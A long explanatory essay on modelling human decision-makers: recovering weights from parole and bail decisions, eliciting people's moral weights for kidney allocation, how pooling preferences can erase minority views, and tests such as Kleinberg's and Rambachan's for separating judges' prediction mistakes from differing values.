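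According to Caplan's *What Factors Affect Parole*, much of the research on parole decisions in that period aimed at objective guidelines like these. The federal commission that succeeded the board was still using a grid in 1982 (Beck and Hoffman, *Reliability in Guideline Application*). Today, the form for the West Virginia Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024) gives 1 to 3 points for the severity of the offence and 0 to 5 for a risk score. Going from medium to very high risk on the form's general risk scale adds 3 points, while going from the least to the most serious offence adds 2. Wang found that this board releases fewer people than its guidelines recommend, so a model trained on its decisions might well recover weights that differ from the printed ones.

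### Why a copy can beat the original

A formula that imitates an expert can be more accurate than the expert. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had read the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple weighted sum to each clinician's judgements. On average, the clinicians' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the formulas' answers had a correlation of 0.31. The gain was small, but the formulas were fitted without using the diagnoses.

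The usual explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. A clinician who is tired, or who has just seen a striking case, may judge the same profile differently on Tuesday and on Thursday. The formula keeps what is constant in the clinician's judgements and drops the rest. If the inconsistency has nothing to do with the truth, then

expert's accuracy = accuracy of the expert's rule × how closely the expert follows it,

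with each term measured as a correlation. An expert whose rule has a correlation of 0.50 with the truth, and who follows it at 0.80, scores 0.40. The formula follows the rule every time and scores 0.50.

But a formula that copies an expert from recorded facts loses the unrecorded information the expert used, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi label U, as well as the noise in the expert's decisions. It outperforms the expert only if the noise did more harm than that information did good.

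The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the clinicians' particular weights hardly mattered. In Goldberg's data, a formula that gave every test scale equal weight reached 0.34, better than the formulas copied from clinicians. Most of its accuracy came from choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each one made a diagnosis more or less likely. A formula fitted directly to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, so when the right answers are available, learning from them works better than learning from an expert.

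Parole boards have no such list of right answers, because the outcome of release is unknown for everyone they refuse and some of their disagreements are about values. A model that copied a board's decisions would be more consistent than the board, but it could also spread the board's prejudices. If members held an applicant's accent against him on some days and not others, and the data recorded accents, the model would apply a smaller penalty to every applicant with that accent.

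The rule that best fits an official's decisions may also be very simple. Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton reported in 2001 that they could model British bail decisions with rules that check a few facts in a fixed order and stop as soon as one settles the matter. These rules don't add up the facts, so a strong point in the defendant's favour further down the list can't outweigh a bad one at the top. If magistrates decide like this, they are not weighing considerations in the ordinary sense, although the law may require them to.

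### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether judges follow simple rules. It examines bail hearings for people accused of misdemeanours in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a court settlement in 2019, the county has released most of these defendants without a hearing. Magistrates decide the harder cases, which include domestic violence, repeated drunk driving and offences committed while awaiting trial. They can grant a personal bond, which lets the defendant go on a promise to return, or require a secured bond, which the defendant must pay or arrange before release.

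The study covers 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and early 2025. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for decision trees at most five yes-or-no questions deep that used facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. They kept every tree that did almost as well as the best one. For some magistrates, this left more than a thousand trees.

Then the researchers identified the decisions that all of a magistrate's good trees got wrong. These "unexplainable" cases made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions, and about 18% overall. They removed these cases and fitted new trees to the rest. The new trees matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's remaining decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. They concluded that judges "generally behave algorithmically".

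Removing cases because the trees got them wrong makes the trees look more accurate. If a magistrate has 1,000 cases and the best tree gets 780 right, its accuracy is 78%. Removing 180 cases that no tree predicted correctly raises the same tree's accuracy to 95%, or 780 out of 820. Similarly, a tree that matches 85% of the cases left after an 18% cut matches only about 70% of the original cases, assuming it would still fail on the ones removed. Before the removal, the best trees' accuracies ranged from 61% to 99%. Even those figures may be too high, because the paper describes no test on cases the trees had not already seen.

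As in Philadelphia, where "no homicide" was nearly always the right forecast, high accuracy alone means little. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases, so always predicting refusal would have been right that often. Only eight of the 21 best trees did better before the awkward cases were removed. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees, because refusal rates differed between magistrates and the researchers had trained the trees to treat grants and refusals as equally important. They also report balanced accuracy, which averages a tree's accuracy on grants and its accuracy on refusals, so always predicting refusal would score 50%. After the removal, the tree for Judge 4 had a balanced accuracy of 93%. The high refusal rate therefore can't explain the headline results, although the removal of awkward cases still can.

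The researchers defend removing the unexplainable cases by arguing that they were noise. They read the paperwork for 100 of them and traced every one to a form error, to charges in another county or to details missing from the data. In one pair of family assault cases with the same charge on record, a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle received a personal bond, while a man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby did not. The magistrate in the second case was using the hearing for its purpose, to find out how bad the assault was. It makes sense to leave such cases out of a study of how magistrates use recorded facts, but not out of a study of whether judges behave like algorithms, because they are the best evidence that magistrates do more than apply a rule to those facts.

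The study is more convincing about the differences between magistrates. Trees fitted to one magistrate's decisions often mispredicted another's. For the magistrate labelled Judge 16, the trees had an error rate of around 6% on the magistrate's own cases and a much higher one on the cases of two colleagues. The sets of trees for Judge 4 and Judge 9 made opposite predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. Because these two magistrates never decided the same case, that figure measures disagreement between the models.

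For a more direct comparison, the researchers matched cases with similar charges, ages and histories. The same magistrate reached the same result in similar cases about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The paper describes 55% as close to random guessing, which is true only if grants and refusals are equally common. If 82.5% of decisions are refusals, two cases picked at random will have the same outcome about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The 76% rate is only about five points above that, and the 55% rate is well below it, which suggests that the matched cases had a different mix of outcomes from the full data. The 21-point gap between the two rates is easier to trust than either rate, because both comparisons started from the same cases.

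Some of the gap may still come from the cases, because the magistrates did not receive identical caseloads. A model that predicted the magistrate from the facts of the case had a balanced accuracy of about 13%, compared with 5% for chance. The difference is modest, and the most influential facts, such as age and warrants, seemed to be spread fairly evenly among the magistrates. A defendant's chance of a personal bond in Harris County probably depends on who is on duty, though the study doesn't establish exactly how much.

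If magistrates follow different rules, anyone modeling "the court" has to choose which magistrate to model. A decision tree trained on all 21 magistrates together would be a compromise that may not match any of them. Even for a single magistrate, the weights are uncertain because many trees fit almost equally well. One good tree for Judge 17 uses the defendant's age, while another does about as well using medical conditions instead. Whether age appears to drive this magistrate's decisions therefore depends on which tree someone sees.

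### When the hearing becomes data

Adding facts to a model can also change the weights it gives to the facts it already includes. *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings* (Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,659 recorded hearings in Kentucky and Nevada, 52% of which ended in parole being granted. The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to rate what the applicant said in each transcript from 1 to 10 on several features, including remorse, evasiveness, blaming others and coherence. They then predicted the boards' decisions with and without these ratings.

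The table gives the estimated change in the chance of parole, in percentage points. The last column adds the speech ratings and basic measures such as the number of questions.

| Fact about the applicant | Background facts and risk level only | With hearing and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of a sex offence | −25 | −20 |
| Convicted of murder | −16 | −14 |
| Black, compared with white | −7 | −5 |
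| Hispanic, compared with white | −6 | 0 |
| Female | +18 | +14 |
| Ten years older | −2 | −1 |
| One level higher on the risk assessment | −28 | −25 |

Each extra point of remorse was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of parole, and each extra point of coherence with a rise of about 5. Büschken and colleagues conclude that models that ignore speech give a biased picture of how boards use the other facts. For sex offences, a model without speech appears to attribute some refusals to the offence itself when they had more to do with what the applicant said about it.

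But the offence, or the applicant's race, may affect the decision partly through what the applicant says. Suppose a board presses sex offenders harder and they become evasive under questioning. Some of the effect of the offence would then appear in the second column as an effect of evasiveness. The smaller gap for Black applicants is hard to interpret for the same reason. The researchers acknowledge that a rating of coherence may reflect education, class and racial differences in speech. If a board marks down applicants who don't speak like its members, the racial disparity remains, but part of it would appear in the model as an effect of coherence. The change is also small relative to the uncertainty, since the underlying coefficient for Black applicants moved by about one standard error, from −0.385 to −0.252.

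By contrast, *Access to Justice via Parole* (2025), a study of 2,361 Israeli cases, found that minority prisoners had lower odds of parole only after the researchers accounted for a range of other factors. Neither result shows that the model with more factors is the right one. The weight a model gives to race depends on which other factors it includes, and researchers have to justify that choice on grounds other than how well the model fits the data.

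The speech ratings also deserve some caution. Five research assistants agreed with the language model on 39 of 40 hearings it had rated high or low for remorse, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy in the middle of the scale, where many applicants fell. Much about the decisions also remains unexplained. A standard measure of fit rose from 0.159 to 0.205, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

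The weight on self-serving regret, such as complaining about years lost in prison, was surprisingly positive. The researchers treated such regret as evidence that a person had not changed, but applicants who expressed more of it were more likely to get parole, by about 3 points for each point on the scale. Perhaps boards hear it as honesty, or perhaps it comes up most in hearings that are already going well. The regression can't distinguish these explanations.

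### From a pattern to a reason

A recovered weight is ambiguous in the same way even when it has the expected sign. Suppose a model of California's decisions showed that panels refuse applicants who, like Thomas, dodged restitution. Some commissioners might see dodging restitution as a lack of remorse, others might see it as a sign that the applicant will break parole conditions, and others might simply resent it. Their decisions would look the same in the data, but they would respond differently if Thomas paid the money back. To predict what a board will do when circumstances or the law change, we need to know why it made its past decisions as well as what it decided.

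In a later study, published in 2003, Dhami found that a simple rule fitted most bail decisions in two London courts. The rule was based on whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, and on what an earlier court or the police had done. The magistrates may have been deferring to others, in which case defendants were not getting an independent decision, or they may have looked at the same evidence and agreed.

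Written reasons help, though an official can write them after making up their mind. The federal board required panels to explain departures from the grid, so panels gave reasons for those decisions but much less explanation when they followed the grid.

A consistent pattern of decisions isn't necessarily right. Leslie Wilkins, who helped to design the federal guidelines, made this point in his foreword to the 1973 report of the Parole Decision-Making Project. He called a board fair if it treated similar people alike, and used "justice" only for agreement with a standard outside the board's own decisions. A board that kept every car thief in prison for ten years would be fair in his sense. Judging whether ten years was right would require evidence about the consequences, such as Kleinberg and colleagues sought for bail in New York, or a view about what car thieves deserve, perhaps based on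 asking people which weights they would endorse.

A recovered rule gives a board something specific to debate. Wilkins suggested that if a court ruled out a factor, researchers could remove it from the model and see how the expected decisions changed. In the 1975 grid, a prisoner with very good prospects served about 23 months longer for robbery than for minor theft. The board reviewed the grid every six months, and a member who believed that parole should depend on risk alone would have had to defend that difference or vote to change it.

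## Can people's moral weights be elicited and built into a model?

Weights inferred from past decisions describe what officials did, which may differ from what they or anyone else would defend. In preference elicitation, researchers instead ask people to choose between cases, then infer weights from their choices. The best-studied example is kidney allocation. There are fewer kidneys than patients, and choosing between two patients means comparing things like extra years of life and time already spent waiting.

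### From choices to weights

The researcher first decides which attributes will describe each patient. Participants then see two patients at a time and choose who should get the only kidney. From these choices, the researcher estimates a weight for each attribute, so that the patient with the higher total is usually the one the participant chose. Suppose one participant's choices produce these weights:

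| Attribute | Weight | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.1 per year | 20 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Years waiting | 0.2 per year | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Dependent children | 0.5 per child | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.4 | | 2.3 |

For this participant, a dependent child counts as much as five extra years of life. A standard method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between the totals into a probability:

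probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's total − B's total)).

Here the gap is 0.1, so the participant should choose A about 52% of the time. If B had a second child, B's total would rise to 2.8 and the probability of choosing A would fall to 40%. A computer adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the participant's actual choices as well as possible. The researcher then either pools the participants' choices or averages their weights, and uses the result to rank patients.

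A weighted sum assumes that every extra year of waiting counts equally. A participant who thinks that waiting time counts only after five years might see two pairs of patients without children.

| | Patient C | Patient D | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Gains 12 years, has waited 1 | Gains 10 years, has waited 4 | C |
| Second pair | Gains 12 years, has waited 5 | Gains 10 years, has waited 8 | D |

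In the first pair, neither patient has waited more than five years, so she chooses C, who would live longer. In the second, D has waited three years past the cut-off, which she thinks matters more than two years of life, so she chooses D. But in both pairs, C would live two years longer and D has waited three years longer. If L is the weight on a year of life and W the weight on a year of waiting, her first choice requires 2L > 3W and her second requires 3W > 2L. No weights satisfy both, and collecting more of her choices would not change this.

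A researcher who knew about the cut-off could replace "years waiting" with "years waiting beyond five", and the weighted sum would work again. But the next participant might use a different cut-off, or none.

### A trial on a simulated kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) is an early demonstration of the whole process. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software finds the swaps, and committees often set the priorities it uses.

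The researchers asked 100 online workers to name attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and ought to ignore. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came next, followed by general health. Dependents and criminal records came up much less often. The researchers kept the top three and gave each two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and another 289 people judged every pair.

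The researchers pooled the 8,092 choices and gave each type of patient a score. The most popular type, a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem, was set at 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, which means people would choose the first over the second about 81% of the time (1 / 1.236). A 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

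These scores reflect how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more important they think it is to save that patient. If everyone slightly preferred the 30-year-old, she would win every comparison and her score would be far above the rest. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that achieved the largest possible number of transplants.

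The researchers tested the new algorithm in 20 simulations of five years each. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every type. The new one matched about the same share overall, but it matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results hardly changed.

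With kidneys, only the ranking of patients mattered because the supply of compatible donors limited how many could get one. A parole board has no fixed number of releases, so it can release both of two applicants or neither. Even if everyone would rather release Thomas than another prisoner, that doesn't show whether Thomas's risk is acceptable. To learn that, a researcher would have to ask people a different kind of question, such as how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one robbery.

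Because each attribute had only two values, the study also couldn't detect cut-offs. Participants who saw only 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds couldn't show that they cared about age only above 60. Freedman and colleagues didn't recommend using their weights on real patients. They first wanted finer attributes, expert advice, and the involvement of patients, donors and hospital staff.

### The same dilemma on ten different days

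Weights fitted to someone's choices are useful only if that person would choose much the same way again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They gave participants up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices between two kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding those who answered fewer than half of the questions.

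When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, people almost never changed their answers. Participants departed from their usual answer about 10% of the time on the one contested pair in the first study, and about 12% to 14% of the time on the three contested pairs in the second. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

In one contested pair of patients, the first would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, had one elderly dependent and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three, had no dependents and was obese. They also differed in how many hours they could work after the transplant. The first patient received 53% of the choices.

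Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On that pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average to give their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. They changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as in the 2.4 against 2.3 example. The Bradley-Terry model predicts some switching in such cases, so switching alone doesn't refute it.

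People's answers are least stable in close cases, which makes their moral weights harder to estimate because close cases reveal the most about how a person trades one attribute against another. Active learning, in which a program picks each new pair of cases based on earlier answers, can reduce the number of questions, but a program that picks close cases will also collect the least stable answers. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), how well active learning works depends partly on the assumptions it makes about people's moral preferences, and researchers should also consider how much people's answers are likely to vary.

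Boerstler and colleagues also trained separate models on each participant's sessions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. This small gap exaggerates people's inconsistency, because each same-person model learned from a single session, whereas the models of different people learned from all of their sessions. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models trained on single sessions still agreed only 88% of the time. Too little data could therefore account for more than half of the apparent inconsistency.

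The participants were mostly American, and their answers had no real consequences. Doctors or parole commissioners might be more consistent because they have thought about such cases before, or less consistent if they are tired or under pressure.

### Twenty people explain their reasoning

Surveys record what people choose but not how they decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide by interviewing 20 members of the US public online. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which attributes should count, judged three pairs of patients aloud and gave their views on AI. The first pair pitted two attributes the participant cared about against each other. The other two pairs came from Boerstler's study and again divided participants,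 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

Ten of the 20 participants used cut-offs or treated an attribute in some other way that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Four counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others cared about dependents only if the patient or the children were young. One participant put more weight on waiting time in the third pair than in the second because the patients in the third pair were closer on everything else.

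People also simplified the hard choices in different ways. Some gave each patient points, while others ignored small differences and decided by whichever remaining attribute seemed most important. In the third pair, one participant chose by years of life gained and another by waiting time, so they picked different patients.

Participants also had different reasons for the same weight. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient wouldn't look after the new kidney. Others thought the patient was partly to blame for the illness. A survey would show a negative weight on drinking for both groups, but only the first group would have reason to drop it if the patient had reliably stopped. In parole, the seriousness of an offence can likewise count both as evidence of how the person will behave and as a measure of blame.

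Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant. Six expressed doubt about their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. If someone changes their mind because they thought of a better reason, a model that averages their earlier and later answers will represent a view they no longer hold.

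Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight. One participant liked the idea that a computer could spare people the guilt of choosing, while another feared that AI would lack empathy.

A study of 20 people can show that these ways of reasoning exist, but not how common they are. The participants came from an online recruitment site, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people, and they didn't need any experience of kidney disease. Some of the cut-offs may have come from the interview itself. The researchers told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and participants used that range to judge waiting times. People's explanations may also differ from what drove their choices.

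Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions. Their interviews show that such models misdescribe how some people reason, but each person compared only three pairs of patients, too few to show how often the models would choose the wrong patient. Many participants picked "assign weights and add them up" as the best description of their own method, though they could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much. In Boerstler's studies, random forests, which can represent cut-offs, predicted about 90% of each participant's choices on average, which might be enough for a hospital that only wanted to predict choices.

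### Should a model reason as its users do?

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, argue in *Position* that predicting people's choices is often not enough. They say that many people, especially when the stakes are high, want an AI system that reasons as they would with enough time and information and describes its reasoning truthfully. The paper calls this cognitive alignment. It argues that some people and organisations may refuse to let any other kind of AI act for them, but it doesn't claim that cognitive alignment always leads to better decisions.

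To support this, they surveyed 150 people in the US and kept 142 responses. The survey described three kinds of AI, which participants had to assume were equally accurate. One couldn't explain its decisions, one gave accurate explanations of reasoning that might feel foreign, and one gave accurate explanations and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". A clear majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 domains, including bail, medical allocation, military targeting and advice on moral dilemmas. For predicting the weather or scheduling meetings, people were much more likely to have no preference.

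The bail result supports the argument less than it first appears to. The question was about "determining your eligibility for parole or bail", so participants imagined themselves as the person being judged. A prisoner may well want a system that reasons like a thoughtful human, but this doesn't mean the system should reason like the commissioner who uses it. Because equal accuracy was assumed, the result also doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for familiar reasoning, which is the hardest choice.

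In another part of the survey, participants rated from 0 to 5 how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI system. The rating for making the same decisions they would was 0.37 points higher for high-stakes decisions than for low-stakes ones, while the rating for correcting errors and biases was 0.76 points higher. People apparently want a system that decides as they would but also corrects their errors and biases.

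Keswani and colleagues give two reasons why current methods fall short of cognitive alignment. Many models, including neural networks, are too complex for anyone to verify that an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. Simpler models, such as weighted sums, are easier to inspect but may not reflect how the user reasons. They propose that developers ask people for reasons as well as choices, then show them the resulting model and let them correct it. In their example, a hiring manager says she values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. The system could point out the conflict and ask whether it should follow her stated value or her past choices.

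The opposing view is that a good model should differ from its users. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they copied because they left out the clinicians' inconsistency. Freedman and colleagues note that people often have racial or gender biases that they reject and wouldn't want a machine to learn. An AI system that reasons differently from its user may also catch mistakes the user would miss. Critics quoted in the position paper add that trust should depend mainly on performance.

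The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Keswani's team wants AI to copy how people reason when they are calm and informed. If a commissioner is harsher late in the day and would be embarrassed to learn it, both sides would want the model to leave out that extra harshness. They disagree about a commissioner who, after careful thought, still gives great weight to an applicant's failure to express remorse. A developer who removes that weight as a bias is overruling the commissioner's values and needs some authority to do so, such as a law or evidence that expressed remorse predicts nothing.

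Vincent Conitzer, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg all worked on the kidney exchange demonstration, the stability study, the interviews and the position paper. OpenAI and Duke University helped fund the last three. The group is candid about the studies' limits, and several of its findings count against methods it had used itself, but other teams would need to repeat the studies with doctors, patients or parole officials.

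### Whose weights, and what happens when they are combined

Keswani and colleagues concluded from their interviews that people reason so differently that developers should model each person individually. That suits a doctor's personal AI assistant. In parole, a model tailored to each commissioner would preserve the problem seen in Houston, where decisions seemed to depend partly on which magistrate was on duty. A public body needs one set of weights, or at least one set of limits on them, and somebody has to choose whose views go into it.

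Expertise only partly settles whose weights a model should use. Doctors know how long a transplant is likely to last, but, as Freedman and colleagues point out, medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much a patient's children should count. In parole, victims, prisoners, taxpayers and commissioners all have a claim to be heard, and they would probably give different answers. The law also limits how survey results could be used, since a parole panel couldn't take punishment into account even if the English public gave it heavy weight.

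Pooling people's choices can erase a minority view. Suppose 60 of 100 people think heavy drinking should count against a patient who needs a kidney, and 40 think it should never count. They compare two patients who differ only in how much they drank. The 40 have to choose someone, so they split evenly, and the lighter drinker wins 80 to 20. If an algorithm then uses scores based on these choices to break ties, the lighter drinker gets the kidney every time. The 40 would have wanted a coin toss, but the survey gave them no way to say so.

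Close majorities are also unreliable. Boerstler and colleagues warn that because participants often changed their answers, the patient chosen 53% of the time in their contested pair isn't clearly the preferred one. Collecting more answers would reduce the random variation, but the result would still go against the minority's preference.

Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. In an assembly, the 40 could explain why they think drinking is irrelevant and perhaps persuade some of the others, but they could still lose the vote. If a society thinks some considerations, such as race, should never count, it has to exclude them before adding up preferences.

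Averaging can also give a minority too much influence. Suppose nine members of a parole panel think a harmful release is 4 times as bad as a needless refusal, and the tenth thinks it is 100 times as bad. The average ratio is 13.6:1, which means refusing release when the risk is above about 7%. Converting each member's ratio into a threshold and averaging those gives about 18%, and a majority vote gives 20%. An applicant with a 15% risk would stay in prison under the first method and be released under the other two.

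## When an official departs from the forecast, is it a mistake or a different value?

Suppose a commissioner refuses to release Thomas even though a well-tested forecast puts his chance of a new conviction at 3%. She may have overestimated the danger, noticed something at the hearing that the forecast left out, or accepted the 3% and refused him anyway, to punish him or to protect her job. The board's records wouldn't show which, as with California's refusals of low-risk applicants.

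The remedies differ, though. A better forecast would help a commissioner who had misjudged the danger, but it would do harm if it led her to ignore something real that she had noticed. If she was punishing Thomas, a better forecast would make no difference, and the remedy depends on whether the law allows her to punish him.

### How a model can look better than it is

Omitted considerations, which economists call omitted payoffs, are aims that an official pursues but the model's target leaves out. Imagine a parole board that hears the cases of 100 burglars, each with a 30% chance of rearrest, and 100 murderers, each with a 5% chance. The board releases 60 burglars and 20 murderers, which leads to 19 expected rearrests. A model that counts only rearrests would release 80 murderers and no burglars, which leads to 4. The model seems to prevent 79% of the rearrests without keeping any more people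 in prison.

But the board may have denied parole to those murderers because it thought they had not served long enough. The change would still avoid 15 rearrests, but the comparison leaves out the harm the board would see in freeing 60 more murderers early and keeping 60 burglars in prison after they had served the time they deserved.

Selective labels can mislead in a different way. Imagine 100 applicants with identical files. At the hearing, only 60 describe a believable plan for life outside. The panel releases them and refuses the other 40. If released, 6 of the 60 (10%) and 16 of the 40 (40%) would be rearrested. The records contain outcomes only for the 60, so a model trained on them gives all 100 applicants a risk of 10%. The panel then appears to have refused 40 low-risk people, when their real risk was 40%.

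If the plans had told the panel nothing, the 40 would also have had a 10% risk, and the records would be identical. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for judging a new system come from the same decisions the system is meant to improve.

### Bail in New York City

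Bail decisions involve fewer considerations than parole. The defendant has not been convicted of the charge, so the judge should not impose punishment. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. A judge who jails someone very likely to return therefore has fewer legitimate reasons for doing so than a parole board has for denying release.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges with an algorithm, using bail decisions in New York City. The algorithm builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. To deal with selective labels (only released defendants can show how they behave when free), the study uses the more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient judges'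 records show what happens when some of the people a strict judge would have jailed are released.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 144 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss court. The researchers can rank the lenient judge's 900 by predicted risk and count the riskiest 100 as jailed. If 45 of those 100 missed court, 99 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm has released as many people as the strict judge, with 21 fewer missed court dates, and the calculation uses only observed outcomes.

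This method provides no evidence about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. A simulation that releases some of them has to estimate how they would have behaved from the behaviour of similar people who went free.

In one of Kleinberg's simulations, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The researchers' main measure of "crime" is failure to appear in court. Both figures are upper estimates, since the simulation lets the algorithm's ranking decide every case, whereas judges who receive a score as advice can ignore it.

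The judges might also have been trying to prevent violence or avoid racial inequity, even if that meant more missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked whether the algorithm's gains conflicted with those aims. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. A judge with all of these aims would still have had reason to prefer the algorithm's choices.

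That answers the tested objections well, but it works only for aims that someone has measured. If a judge releases a mother because nobody else can look after her children, and she then misses her court date, the missed date counts against the judge even though the data leave out the children's need for care.

### Could any consistent values explain the decisions?

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests whether any stable set of preferences, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could have produced a judge's decisions. If none could, he concludes that the judge makes systematic prediction mistakes. He doesn't need to list the judge's aims, because the test allows almost any preferences. It also allows the judge to know things that the records omit.

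Without further assumptions, every judge would pass, because a researcher could explain any pattern of decisions by supposing that the judge's values change with every detail of the defendant, or that the judge has excellent private information. Rambachan therefore adds two restrictions. First, he assumes that some recorded facts affect only how risky the judge thinks a defendant is, not how bad the judge thinks each kind of error would be. Second, he uses the random assignment of cases to work out a range for how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and assumes that their behaviour falls within it.

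The hypothetical judge below fails the test if we assume that the length of a defendant's record affects only the judge's view of the risk.

| | Short criminal record | Long criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 50 | 20 |
| Released and missed court | 4 (8%) | 8 (40%) |
| Jailed | 50 | 80 |
| Jailed who would have missed court | At most 15 (30%) | Not needed for the test |

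The "at most 15" comes from a more lenient colleague's cases. She released 90 of 100 similar defendants with short records, and nine of the 90 missed court. Even if all ten she jailed would have missed it too, the total would be only 19 in 100. Four of the defendants the first judge released missed court, so at most 15 of those he jailed would have done so.

He therefore released people who missed court 40% of the time and jailed people who would have missed it at most 30% of the time. No single decision threshold justifies both, because the releases require a threshold of at least 40% and the jailings require one of at most 30%. Private information can't justify these decisions either, because if he had used it well, the people he released would have been safer than the people he jailed.

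The judge could still defend himself by claiming two thresholds. He would have to hold that a missed court date is at most 1.5 times as bad as a needless jailing when the defendant has a long record, but at least 2.3 times as bad when the record is short. Hardly anyone would defend being more careful about needlessly jailing people with long records. But if the long-record group were instead 18-year-olds and the short-record group 40-year-olds, the same numbers could reflect a reasonable value, because a judge might well believe that jail does more damage to an 18-year-old.

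So the test can separate mistakes from values only after someone decides which values a judge may hold. In one version, Rambachan allows judges' preferences to vary with a defendant's race, since some judges may discriminate, but assumes that earlier missed court dates affect only judges' beliefs about risk. Under a range of such assumptions, he estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These mistakes were concentrated among the defendants a model would rate safest or riskiest. Judges treated these two groups as more alike than they were.

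The 20% is a minimum. A judge who passes may still predict badly, because the test finds a mistake only when no other explanation is possible under its assumptions. Kleinberg's comparison allowed for fewer other explanations. Rambachan points out that it pooled all the judges, so it could identify mistakes only by assuming that they shared the same values and private information, and that their values didn't vary with the defendant.

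However, the two studies are not independent. According to the UChicago Crime Lab (2024), the New York data are those that Kleinberg's team originally analysed. Rambachan first reported his results with Jens Ludwig, a member of that team.

Rambachan also simulated letting an algorithm make the decisions. He scored each policy by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailings, assuming the worst case consistent with the missing outcomes. When the algorithm replaced error-prone judges only for the safest and riskiest defendants, the results were never worse than the judges' own and were up to 20% better. The results of replacing all their decisions depended on the weights and could be up to 25% worse. So even if a judge makes provable mistakes in some cases, the algorithm may not be the better choice in all of them.

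### Overrides that add information

The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Some judges override because they are more lenient or stricter than the algorithm, which is a difference in values. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as that judge.

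Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released miss court or commit another offence. If the judge had instead released the 80% that the algorithm rated safest, the figure might have been 14%. Leniency can't explain the gap, because the same number of people are released either way. The gap arises because the judge's overrides replaced safer defendants with riskier ones.

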